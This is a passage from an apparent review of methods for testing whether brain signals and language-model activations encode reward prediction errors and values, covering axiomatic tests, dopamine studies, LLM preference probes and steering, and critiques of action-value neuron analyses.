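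The labels constrain the scale of a reward model. If two responses score 2 and 1, doubling both scores raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 73% to 88%, and the training data will show which prediction is more accurate. But as with the gambler's choices, the scale combines strength of preference with consistency of choice.

### Testing for a prediction error without choosing a reward function

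Computing prediction errors for an ordinary regression requires assuming one reward function and one learning rule. If the regression fails, the signal may still be a prediction error under other assumptions. Caplin and Dean instead ask whether any reward function could make the signal a prediction error.

They took the idea from the theory of choice. Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, explains it with snacks. If someone picks a Jaffa Cake from a large selection, they should still pick it from any smaller selection that includes it. When there are finitely many snacks and we see a choice from every possible selection, this rule holds exactly when some set of fixed values explains the choices. We can therefore test whether such values exist without guessing them. (The dinner guest who changed apples when the large one disappeared breaks the rule.)

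For prediction errors, the data are responses to prizes that come from lotteries. Write D(z, p) for the average signal when prize z arrives from lottery p. The signal counts as a prediction error if we can give every lottery a number r(p), and every prize the number r(z) of the lottery that delivers it for certain, so that

D(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p))

Here E is a function that rises with the reward received, falls with the reward predicted, and takes the same value whenever the two are equal. It doesn't have to be the difference between them. Three conditions follow.

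- If one prize produces a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it must do so for every lottery that can deliver both.
- If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same must hold for any other prize that both lotteries can deliver.
- Prizes that were certain in advance must all produce the same response.

With only two prizes, these three conditions are also sufficient, so any signal that meets them is a prediction error under some reward function. With more prizes, a signal can meet all three and still have inconsistencies, such as cycles, which Caplin and Dean exclude by adding two technical conditions.

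Suppose the prizes are winning and losing $5. Signals A and B, which are invented, respond identically to wins and differently to losses.

| Chance of winning | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, signals A and B | – | 15 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Loss, signal A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Loss, signal B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – |

Signal A passes because wins produce a larger response than losses when the chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, both responses fall as winning becomes more likely, and a certain win produces the same response as a certain loss. The signal changes four times as fast for wins as for losses, which is allowed because E needn't be a straight line.

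Signal B passes the first and third conditions but fails the second. The responses to wins imply that the 75% lottery had a higher predicted reward than the 25% lottery, but the responses to losses imply the reverse, and no choice of rewards can reconcile the two. B looks more like a measure of how striking an outcome is, with wins a little more striking than losses.

We might not have caught the problem with a regression. If we count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the prediction error is the outcome minus the chance of winning. Across the eight averages in the table, this error correlates at 0.94 with signal A and at 0.71 with signal B, and many researchers would consider 0.71 a good result.

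### Which brain signals pass

In *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) applied the test to brain scans. They used the lotteries in the table, with real wins and losses of $5. Dean gives the sample as 12 people and 2,975 trials. They pooled everyone's data as though it came from one person. Because they estimated a separate response for each combination of prize and lottery, they never had to compute a prediction error.

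Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, met all three conditions, but activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, did not. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that no prediction-error model can account for the insula's activity, and suggest that it reflects something like the salience of an outcome.

The insula's violation is stronger evidence than the accumbens's pass, because one clear violation shows that a signal cannot be a prediction error for any reward function, while a pass shows only that it could be one. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) warns that the accumbens signal may combine two signals with different timing. For example, one group of cells might respond to a win with 10 and to a loss with 0, and another might respond a little later with minus 10 times the chance of winning. A scanner too slow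 to separate the two responses would record their sum, which passes all three conditions even though neither group computes a prediction error.

Faster recordings give this worry some support. Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015), in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, recorded electrical activity from the accumbens of people with epilepsy who had electrodes there for treatment. Patients accepted or refused gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money. In all five with usable recordings, signals after the outcome correlated with prediction errors, but a simple difference between wins and losses explained them better. After the outcome, only one patient's signal still varied with the gamble's expected value, and not in the way a prediction error requires.

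The recordings came from only five patients, and this kind of recording mostly reflects input arriving at the cells. It doesn't measure dopamine, and Stenner and colleagues note that dopamine release in the rat accumbens does meet the criteria. So whether the same region meets the criteria can depend on what the instrument measures.

Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, found a similar split. They used MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head every few milliseconds, while 17 people gambled for £1. About 200 milliseconds after the outcome, separate signals reflected whether the person had won and how likely the outcome had been. A signal that met the conditions appeared at about 320 milliseconds.

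They also recorded the feedback-related negativity, a brain wave that many researchers had treated as a prediction error. It is the difference between the electrical responses to losses and to wins. The difference was clear, but the two responses behind it didn't meet the conditions. The table of invented signals shows how subtraction can hide such a violation. Win minus loss at 25%, 50% and 75% is 13, 10 and 7 for signal A, and 11, 6 and 1 for signal B. Both differences shrink steadily, so they don't reveal that B violates the conditions.

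All these studies share a weakness in how they test the third condition, which requires two responses to be equal. In practice, researchers treat it as met when they fail to find a difference. Talmi and colleagues, for instance, excluded only places where certain wins and certain losses differed detectably. Noisy data will therefore often meet this condition, although noise makes the other two harder to meet.

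### A recent application to fear

Prediction errors also matter in fear research, where some researchers hope to use bodily responses to tell when a memory is open to change. In *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) checked whether sweating (measured as skin conductance), pupil size, heartbeat and breathing behave like prediction errors. They used the conditions rather than a regression, partly because different learning models give highly correlated errors and partly because the relation between errors and neural signals is far from linear.

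The first analysis combined eight earlier experiments with 264 people. One cue came before an unpleasant electric shock half the time, and a second, safe cue never did. Shocks increased sweating. When the first cue wasn't followed by a shock, the outcome was better than expected. If sweating tracked prediction error, meaning how much worse things were than expected, people should have sweated less in that case than after the safe cue, but they sweated more. Breathing also contradicted this account, and pupil and heart responses didn't support it.

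When a shock and an escape were equally likely, and so equally surprising, the shock produced a larger bodily response. This suggests that the response did not depend only on how surprising the outcome was.

A new experiment on 29 people used cues with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of shock, and found no consistent effect of this probability on any of the four responses. This null result is weaker evidence than the contradiction in the larger data set, since a bigger sample might reveal a small effect. Liu and colleagues couldn't test the third condition, because no cue always led to a shock. They also stress that the brain may compute prediction errors that don't show up in the skin or the pupils. Still, their result is evidence against the common practice of calling the response to a missing shock a "prediction error" because it is larger when the shock was expected.

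### A proposal for networks

The same test could be run on a network's activations, as proposed below. Xu and colleagues' "dopamine neurons" would be natural candidates, because the name is based on their tracking prediction errors under one assumed reward, a correct final answer.

A researcher can test a candidate unit using partial solutions to mathematics problems. The model finishes each one many times, which gives an estimate of its chance of success. The researcher keeps some with chances near 25%, 50% and 75%, and some that the model nearly always or almost never finishes correctly. After each partial solution, the researcher inserts a verdict that the solution will turn out right or wrong, and records the unit as the network reads it. The partial solution serves as the lottery and the verdict as the prize. At all three middle levels, a verdict of "right" should produce a larger response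 than a verdict of "wrong" (or a smaller one, if the unit's sign is reversed). Both responses should fall as the chance of success rises, and verdicts that were certain in advance should produce the same response.

This would exclude two explanations that matter more for a language model than for a brain. A unit that merely detects the word "right" would respond to it equally at every level, even when the verdict was already certain. A network trained to predict text is also likely to contain units that track how unexpected the text is. Such a unit would respond less to good news and more to bad news as the chance of success rose, which is the same error as in signal B.

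The recordings would contain no measurement noise, but responses would vary with the wording and the problem, so almost everything would fail a strict test. Economists have the same difficulty with people who are occasionally inconsistent. One solution is to find the largest subset of the data that obeys the rule and compare its size with what random choices would produce. In an experiment that Dean describes, only 22 of 93 people were perfectly consistent over 50 choices, but 91 of the 93 were more consistent than 95% of random choosers.

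Comparing results with chance is even more important when there are thousands of candidates. If a unit's average responses at the three middle levels were pure noise, it would have a 1 in 72 chance of showing the right pattern in one direction or the other. In a layer of 4,096 such units, about 57 would pass that part of the test by luck, so any unit selected this way would have to pass again on new problems.

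## Predicting internal signals from values fitted to choices

The axioms show whether a signal could be a prediction error for some reward function. To test whether the signal follows a particular agent's values, researchers fit numbers to the agent's choices and use those numbers to predict the signal. This works only if the choices are consistent enough for some set of numbers to fit them.

### Consistency, and how far it extends

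Language models usually pass a consistency test when they choose between two outcomes at a time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the values predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 89%.

Choices that unfold over time are harder. In the US Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models a standard problem from labour economics. Each day, an unemployed worker collects a benefit and gets one job offer. Accepting the offer ends the benefit and fixes the wage for life, while refusing it means waiting for the next day's offer. The worker also has some chance of dying each day. A consistent worker refuses every wage below the benefit and accepts any wage above a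 threshold called the reservation wage.

The threshold reveals how patient the worker is. Suppose the benefit is $100 and every offer is either $120 or $200, with equal chances. If a dollar tomorrow is worth β dollars today (counting the risk of not living to collect it), then a dollar a day for life is worth 1/(1 − β). Taking the low offer is worth 120/(1 − β), while holding out for the high one is worth

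100 / [(1 − β)(1 − β/2)]

The two are equal when β is 1/3, so a worker who takes $120 has a β below 1/3 and one who refuses it has a β above 1/3.

Cook and colleagues counted a model as having a threshold if a step function fitted its answers better than a constant acceptance rate, acceptance rose at the step, and fewer than half the answers on each side contradicted the threshold. Gemma 3, the largest of the eight models with 27 billion parameters, nearly always had a threshold. The smallest, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, accepted almost everything. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 trained for extra reasoning did worse than the ordinary version on some prompts.

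Even when a model had a threshold, sometimes no β could explain it, often because the threshold was below the benefit. Where β existed, its average ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across models, far below usual estimates for people. It also varied within nearly every model, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 under a single prompt. Changing the prompt from selling a financial asset to searching for a job raised one Mistral model's β by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. Researchers looking for "patience" in these networks would therefore first have to specify which β they mean.

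The same models were more consistent when they made a single decision about how to divide a sum of money. Most offered close to half, whatever the sum. But when Cook and colleagues disguised the problem as a currency trade, the models moved towards keeping everything. So a preference can be consistent under one description of a problem and still change under another.

A value fitted to choices may also fail to show up in other behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. They asked about all 2,556 pairs, five times each, and separately had the models rank 36 of the recipients at once. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92. They then examined the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

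When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often when the question involved less-preferred recipients. But recommending a charity is almost the same task as stating a preference for one, so these results give little evidence that the values predict other kinds of behavior.

Reading comprehension is a better test because a preference for a charity should not affect it. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, they found no effect,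 but with only ten recipients per model they could have missed a small one.

Other results are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depends on who gets the resulting donation. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* used preferred outcomes as incentives in a competition and found that the fitted values had no effect on behaviour. The paper notes that harmful outcomes embedded in the same prompts did change behaviour, so the prompts could produce an effect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models in strategic games put less weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment than their answers to standard preference questions implied.

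Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may overwhelm the preferences, or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings but affect little else. If they are shallow, a signal inside the network that matches the fitted values could reflect only how the network answers preference questions. One precaution is to fit the values in one setting and record the signal in another.

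### Predictions that rival explanations don't make

If a cell fires more when a monkey gets more juice, its firing may reflect how much the juice is worth to the monkey, but it could also reflect the volume of juice, the time the valve stays open, or how hard the monkey licks. Even a slow drift in firing over the session could make the cell appear to track the juice's worth.

A high correlation does little to separate worth from volume, even when the two are related by a curve. Let t run from 0 for the smallest amount to 1 for the largest, and let worth be

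u = 3t² − 2t³

This curve is shallow at both ends, and in the middle it is about one and a half times as steep as a straight line. Across 12 evenly spaced amounts, u and t correlate at 0.99. A cell that followed volume exactly would therefore appear to encode value very well, and correlation alone could not distinguish the two kinds of cell with any realistic amount of data from that design.

An experimenter can tell the explanations apart by testing cases where they predict different results. The experimenter can pick options whose worth and volume do not vary together, or keep an option the same and change what it is worth.

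### Utility curves from two monkeys

*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz (2014), used the first approach. Two monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of blackcurrant juice and a gamble that gave one of two amounts with equal probability. The height of a bar on a screen indicated each amount.

The researchers first checked that the monkeys' choices were consistent. Both monkeys took the certain amount when it equalled the gamble's better outcome and took the gamble when the certain amount equalled the worse one. Their choices didn't depend on the previous outcome or on how much juice they had already drunk that day.

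The researchers next estimated the monkey's utility curve. For each gamble, they adjusted a guaranteed amount until the monkey was indifferent between the two. On one day, the monkey valued a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml the same as a guaranteed 0.76 ml. If 0.1 ml has a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml has a utility of 1, the gamble's average utility is 0.5, so 0.76 ml must also have a utility of 0.5. The researchers then built two new gambles, one between 0.1 and 0.76 ml and the other between 0.76 and 1.2 ml. The guaranteed amounts that matched these had utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The researchers repeated the procedure to get closely spaced points, then fitted a smooth curve through them.

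Both curves were S-shaped. The monkeys took risks when the amounts were small, preferring a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml to getting its average of 0.25 ml for certain. They avoided risks when the amounts were large, preferring a certain amount smaller than the average of 1.05 ml to a gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml.

Stauffer and colleagues then tested the curves on choices that hadn't been used to fit them. They used the curves to calculate what 12 new gambles should be worth, and the monkeys' choices agreed well with these values. Average volume would also have predicted these choices fairly well, so the researchers removed the part that it explained. The bend in the curve still predicted what was left.

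The zero point and the unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary, but the shape isn't, so it makes sense to say that one increase in juice is worth twice another.

### Equal surprises, unequal responses

The researchers recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys watched cues for gambles and received the outcomes. The monkeys made no choices during the recordings, because a choice would make it unclear which option's value counts as the prediction.

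In each of the three gambles, the better outcome exceeded the average by 0.15 ml of juice, so the surprise was the same in juice, but it differed in utility. The utilities in the table come from the formula above rather than the monkeys' own curves, which had a similar shape. The table also shows the size of the dopamine response to the better outcome, measured against the cells' baseline variability.

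| Gamble | Surprise in juice | Surprise in utility, from the formula | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.09 | 0.6 |

A cell tracking the error in volume would respond equally to all three. A cell tracking the amount received, or its worth, without subtracting an expectation would respond most to 1.2 ml. The actual cells responded most to 0.8 ml. Of the three accounts, only the utility curve predicts this. The difference was detectable individually in 27 of the 83 neurons.

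The cues could still be a confound. The middle gamble's cue didn't signal a better or worse reward than average, since the gamble's average equalled that of the whole session, but the other two cues had just lowered or raised the cells' firing. Another comparison avoids this problem by looking at responses to the cues themselves. A gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml has the same average as one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, but according to the monkeys' curves (which weren't symmetrical like the formula), the wider gamble was worth more. The monkeys preferred it, and its cue produced a larger dopamine response.

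The researchers also recorded 37 more neurons while giving the monkeys juice without warning, in up to 12 sizes. The responses correlated with the utility curves at 0.94 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Juice volume alone would have correlated with the responses nearly as well, so this result is the least informative in the study, although it looks the most impressive.

The prediction failed for outcomes that were worse than expected. The worse outcome of each gamble was 0.15 ml below the average, and the pauses in the cells' firing should have been deepest for the middle gamble. Across all the neurons, the pauses didn't differ reliably between gambles. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that the cells may fire too slowly at rest to show much of a drop, or that disappointments may follow a different curve from gains. Both explanations are possible, but they were proposed after the result,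 so the match between dopamine and utility is established only for outcomes that were better than expected.

### Changing what a reward is worth

Feeding an animal until it is full is another way to separate a food's worth from its volume or taste. An experimenter lets a rat eat as much as it likes of one food, then tests it with that food and another. The first food looks and tastes as it did before, but the rat wants it less. A signal for worth should therefore fall for the first food and stay up for the second, while a signal for the kind or amount of food shouldn't change. The second food is needed because a full rat is also sleepier, slower and less attentive, and a general loss of interest would lower the response to both foods.

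Dopamine appears to pass a test of this sort. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that devaluing a particular reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, which supports the idea that dopamine reflects value. But the speed of the change is a problem for the standard model of how that value is learned, in which a stored value changes only after the animal experiences a changed reward.

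### The dispute over dopamine

The standard account goes back to a 1997 study in which the firing of 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys matched the prediction error δ. These neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not change their firing when a reward came as predicted. Other groups have found the same pattern in several species and with several recording methods.

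Dudhabhate and Costa separate the difficulties that the account might be able to explain from those it can't. Dopamine release ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when there should be no prediction error. Defenders can explain this if value rises ever more steeply near the goal. Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward of one kind replaces an equally good reward of another kind. To explain this, some researchers propose that different neurons compute errors for different value functions, perhaps one for each kind of reward.

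Other results are harder to fit into the standard framework. Dopamine contributes to learning even when there is no reward, and it affects how readily an animal learns about a stimulus. Rival theories hold that dopamine signals how striking an event is, what caused a reward, or errors in predicting any feature of the world, not only value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the standard framework substantially or to abandon it.

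Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, defends the older view. He describes the signal from the 2014 experiment as a utility prediction error, which is the utility of the reward received minus the average utility expected. He argues that this error in subjective value is one of several signals that dopamine neurons carry. It comes just after a brief response to almost any stimulus, and slower changes accompany movement and arousal.

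Stauffer and colleagues' experiment can't settle this dispute, because they varied only the amount of juice. A neuron that signalled errors about flavour, timing and value would have responded the same way as one that signalled only errors about value. Dudhabhate and Costa note that when an animal performs a task the standard model can solve, its dopamine signals mostly agree with the model. The disagreements appear in tasks the model can't solve. Successful predictions on simple tasks are therefore only weak evidence that a signal carries nothing besides value, though they are good evidence that it carries value.

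### Predicting a language model's preferences

The closest counterpart in AI is Gilg and colleagues' study of Gemma-3-27B. They also tested Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model. The models compared 6,000 tasks in pairs, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set one value against another. When the researchers dropped any one source of tasks and refitted the values, the results correlated with the originals at 0.93 or more.

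The researchers trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the rest. The probe's input was the network's activations at the end of the user's message, which contained a single task. Like the monkeys, the model wasn't choosing between options when the researchers took their measurements, so the probe can't be detecting which of two options the model is about to pick.

On unseen tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted values at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Gemma likes some kinds of task and dislikes others, so a probe could do well just by telling topics apart, such as mathematics from threats, without detecting anything like a preference. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on all topics except one and tested it on the missing topic, repeating this for each of 14 topics. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma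 and 0.87 for Qwen.

The comparison probe, trained on a text encoder that only represents content, did worse than the probes trained on Gemma and Qwen, and the gap grew on unseen topics. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder's probe was trained on the same preference values, so it may have learned some evaluation too. An encoder could also do worse because it represents the tasks less well.

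Another of their experiments shows why the test on unseen topics was needed. They removed the direction defined by the probe's weights from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The new probes were almost as accurate as the first on familiar topics but much less accurate on unseen ones. Many directions in the network predict preferences by tracking topic, and a test set covering the same topics as the training data can't distinguish them from the one that generalises.

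### Changing the preference and keeping the task

Gilg and colleagues ran something like a satiety test by changing the prompt. An instruction such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" shifted both Gemma's choices and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese. The two shifts correlated at about 0.95, and the result held for Qwen.

A probe that detected approving words followed by a matching topic could do this too, but mixed cases would be harder for it. If the prompt says that the model loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, and the task is a mathematics problem about cheese, the words alone don't determine which preference will affect the choice more. In these cases, changes in score still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in choice. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a particular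 subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task on that subject had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks.

Telling Gemma to play an evil character produced the most striking change. The researchers took 500 harmful tasks, wrote a harmless version of each, and placed an answer that carried out the request in the model's turn. The harmful versions ordinarily scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones, but scored 1.15 higher under the evil character. The text encoder received the same words, including the character description, and still scored the harmful versions 1.01 lower, so word content as the encoder represents it can't explain the reversal.

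This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only after the inserted answer. At the end of the user's message, and at every position tested in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank without changing sign. The encoder's scores did reverse in a different test, when a prompt told the model to lie, so instructions can affect them too.

The fitted values provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. The evil character's values correlated with Gemma's ordinary ones at −0.15, so a probe that had only memorised Gemma's ordinary preferences should have done no better than −0.15. The ordinary probe's predictions, made from activations recorded under the evil character, correlated with that character's values at 0.24, which is an improvement but leaves most of the character's preferences unexplained. When the researchers instead trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, a probe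 from the ordinary model failed almost completely, with a correlation of −0.10.

### True and false statements

The probe also separates true statements from false ones, although its training had nothing to do with truth. On Gemma, their average scores were 1.9 standard deviations apart, so a random true statement would outscore a random false one about nine times in ten. On Qwen, the gap was 1.27 standard deviations.

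Gilg and colleagues regard this as a sign that the probe generalises, since a helpful assistant prefers saying true things. It could equally mean that the direction represents something broader than preference among tasks, such as a readiness to go along with any proposal in the text. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, the gap on Gemma reversed to −1.84, so the direction doesn't represent truth itself, though it might represent what the current character would say.

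When the researchers strengthened the direction on one task, the evil character favoured that task, even when it was the harmless one. This shows that the direction doesn't simply measure obedience to the character's description, because strengthening it should then have pushed the character towards the harmful task regardless of where the researchers applied it. However, a general "go ahead with this" signal would still produce the same result.

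### Steering, and what complicates it

The researchers strengthened one task in each pair by adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations while the network read that task, and weakened the other by subtracting it. They tested 150 pairs, each in both orders. At the highest strength, 6% of the typical size of the activations, Gemma chose the strengthened task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Strengthening or weakening just one task had about half the effect, and when both tasks were harmless, almost all of the effect came from weakening.

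These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers settled on the range of strengths after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 pairs included a task they had used when choosing the layer. But neither problem could easily turn a small effect into a swing from 1% to 99%.

An earlier write-up of the project reported a much weaker steering effect. Steering at 3% of the activations' size moved choices by about 17 percentage points, and steering at around 5% made the text incoherent. The earlier experiment used the direction from layer 31 of Gemma's 62 layers, where prediction worked best. In the later version, prediction was best at layer 32, but steering was strongest at layer 23 and worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. The choice of layer probably explains much of the improvement.

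The mismatch makes sense if Gemma compares the tasks in the earlier layers and has a choice ready by the later ones. Gilg and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They presented the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that message into the original run. Copying at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half the time. At layer 35 the effect almost vanished, although a probe could still read the preference there. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the copied activations still reversed about 31% of choices, compared with 84% for the original tasks, so part of what they copied was just a position, such as "pick the second task". A value may therefore be easiest to read at a layer where changing it no longer affects the choice.

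Steering failed on Qwen, although probe accuracy alone would have suggested that Qwen was easier to steer than Gemma. At the layers used to compare steering, the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's (0.95 against 0.87). At the same strength, however, steering moved Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, and strengths up to 40 times as large never moved Qwen's choices by more than 17 points. The Qwen trial used only ten pairs. Qwen also sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction.

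When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma, its choices stayed the same on 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23, where steering was strongest. Removing a random direction changed more choices, up to a quarter of them at some layers. Gilg and colleagues favor the explanation that Gemma's choices depend on many directions, so removing this one makes little difference. They also allow that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to have a visible effect, though removing a random direction was an equally small change and did have one.

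## Ruling out chance and indirect correlations

Gilg and colleagues' correlations are convincing mainly because of the checks that came with them. A signal can correlate significantly with value even if it is unrelated to the task, or if it tracks something that merely accompanies value. Neuroscientists argued at length about both problems in studies of the striatum. By 2018 most of them accepted that neurons there represent action values, meaning the reward an animal expects from each available action, such as going left or right. Prominent studies had classified 10% to 40% of the neurons they recorded there as action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that none of the methods in use could support that conclusion.

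### Neurons that drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first simulated a subject choosing repeatedly between two actions, whose chances of reward changed between the four blocks of each session. The subject learned by the same update rule as the gambler with two slot machines, with a learning rate of 0.1. They then simulated neurons whose firing followed the value of one action, with the randomness of real spikes, and ran the standard analysis, which regresses a neuron's spike count on both action values and classifies the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one slope is significant. The analysis identified 42% of the simulated neurons and missed most of the rest because the spikes were too noisy.

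Next, they simulated neurons with no connection to the task. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and took a small random step after every trial. They randomly paired these neurons with the simulated sessions and repeated the analysis. Again, 42% passed as action-value neurons. With two tests at the 5% level, a little under 10% should have passed by chance.

The false positives arise because firing rates and action values both change slowly. If a neuron's firing rate happens to rise in the first half of a session and fall in the second, it will correlate with any action value that peaked around the middle. The regression treats the roughly 170 trials as independent observations, even though the correlation comes from a single rise and fall.

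Collecting more data doesn't help. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives stayed the same. If a neuron's activity follows a true random walk, longer sessions produce more false positives, because the correlation needed for significance falls as trials accumulate, while the accidental correlations don't fall as much.

Real neurons don't follow random walks, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also tested recordings from unrelated experiments. They regressed the activity of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 39 from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats on action values from simulated sessions. 36% of the monkey neurons and 23% of the rat neurons passed. They also used simulated action values to test neurons from the nucleus accumbens and neighbouring ventral pallidum of rats that had been learning a task, and 43% passed. Two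 earlier groups had tried to account for drift. One shuffled spike counts within each block to estimate what chance would produce, and the other added the neuron's recent spike counts to the regression, but neither method removed enough of the slow change.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test. If a neuron encodes value, its activity should follow the values from its own session better than values from sessions on other days. They regressed each neuron's activity on the values from every session and required the result for its own session to stand out from the others. In simulation, this test identified 29% of the real action-value neurons, and random-walk neurons passed only at the chance rate.

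They then applied the stricter test to the rat recordings, this time with values estimated from the rats' own choices. Ordinary regression classified 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons at the 1% significance level. The stricter test classified 3.6%, when about 2% would pass by chance. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that drift may explain all or much of the apparent value signal in that experiment. The test does miss some real value neurons, but in simulation it lost only about a third of those that ordinary regression found (at a looser significance level), compared with almost nine in ten here. They couldn't check the best-known recordings from the dorsal striatum, because the raw data weren't public.

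### Neurons that track the choice

Their other objection concerns neurons that do take part in the task but encode the policy. They simulated a learner that, like the actor Hayden and Niv described, stores no value for either action. It has a single number W and chooses action 1 with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−W)). After each trial, W changes by

α × (2R − 1) × (a − P)

where R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.17 and P at 0.5, a win on action 1 raises W by 0.085 and a loss lowers it by the same amount.

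An experimenter can still fit action values to this learner's choices. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded P and regressed their activity on the fitted values. Of these neurons, 38% correlated significantly with exactly one value, so the standard analysis classified them as action-value neurons. P rises with the fitted value of action 1 and falls with that of action 2, so a neuron that encodes P correlates with both. But because the spikes are noisy, often only one correlation reaches significance, and the analysis treats the other as zero. Adding the choice to the regression barely helped, as 36% still passed. When they excluded every neuron that correlated with the choice, 24% still passed.

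A better method uses the sum and the difference of the two action values. The policy depends on the difference, so a policy neuron's activity should correlate with the difference but not the sum, while the activity of a neuron that encodes one action's value should correlate with both. The method works only if the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, which the reward probabilities in the simulated task ensure.

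| Chance of reward, action 1 | Chance of reward, action 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each sum occurs once with each difference, so knowing one gives no information about the other. To deal with drift as well, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest marking each of the four pairs with a colour and presenting the colours in random order across trials. Once the animal has learned the reward chances, the experimenter regresses the spikes on them rather than on values estimated trial by trial, which would still change slowly. In simulation, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons. An experiment would therefore be evidence of action-value neurons only if more than 5% of the recorded neurons passed.

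Even then, researchers have to decide what counts as an action-value neuron. A neuron whose activity tracks three-quarters of one action's value minus a quarter of the other's would pass both tests. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein accept that no analysis can exclude every such alternative.

### Recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys

Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) by reanalysing recordings from their earlier experiments. In one task, 27 rats ran through a T-shaped maze and chose the left or right side for water, in blocks of about 40 trials. In another, three monkeys chose between a small amount of juice soon and a larger amount later. The values in the monkey task varied at random from trial to trial, so slow drift couldn't be mistaken for them.

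They first measured how serious drift was in data like theirs, using artificial neurons whose trial-to-trial fluctuations matched those of the real ones. Just over 10% of these neurons passed the ordinary regression test, when 5% should have. This excess was much smaller than in the random-walk simulation.

They then ran four tests on the rat data, each of which compares a neuron's correlation with value against correlations from surrogate data. One, from Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, replaces the session's behaviour with behaviour from other sessions. Another replaces the animal's choices with choices simulated by a learning model fitted to the same animal. The other two keep the real behaviour and scramble the neural record. They split the record into slow and fast waves and randomly shift the timing of each wave without changing its size, so the surrogate neuron drifts about as much as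 the real one but at different moments. About 5% of the artificial neurons passed each test, which is the correct rate.

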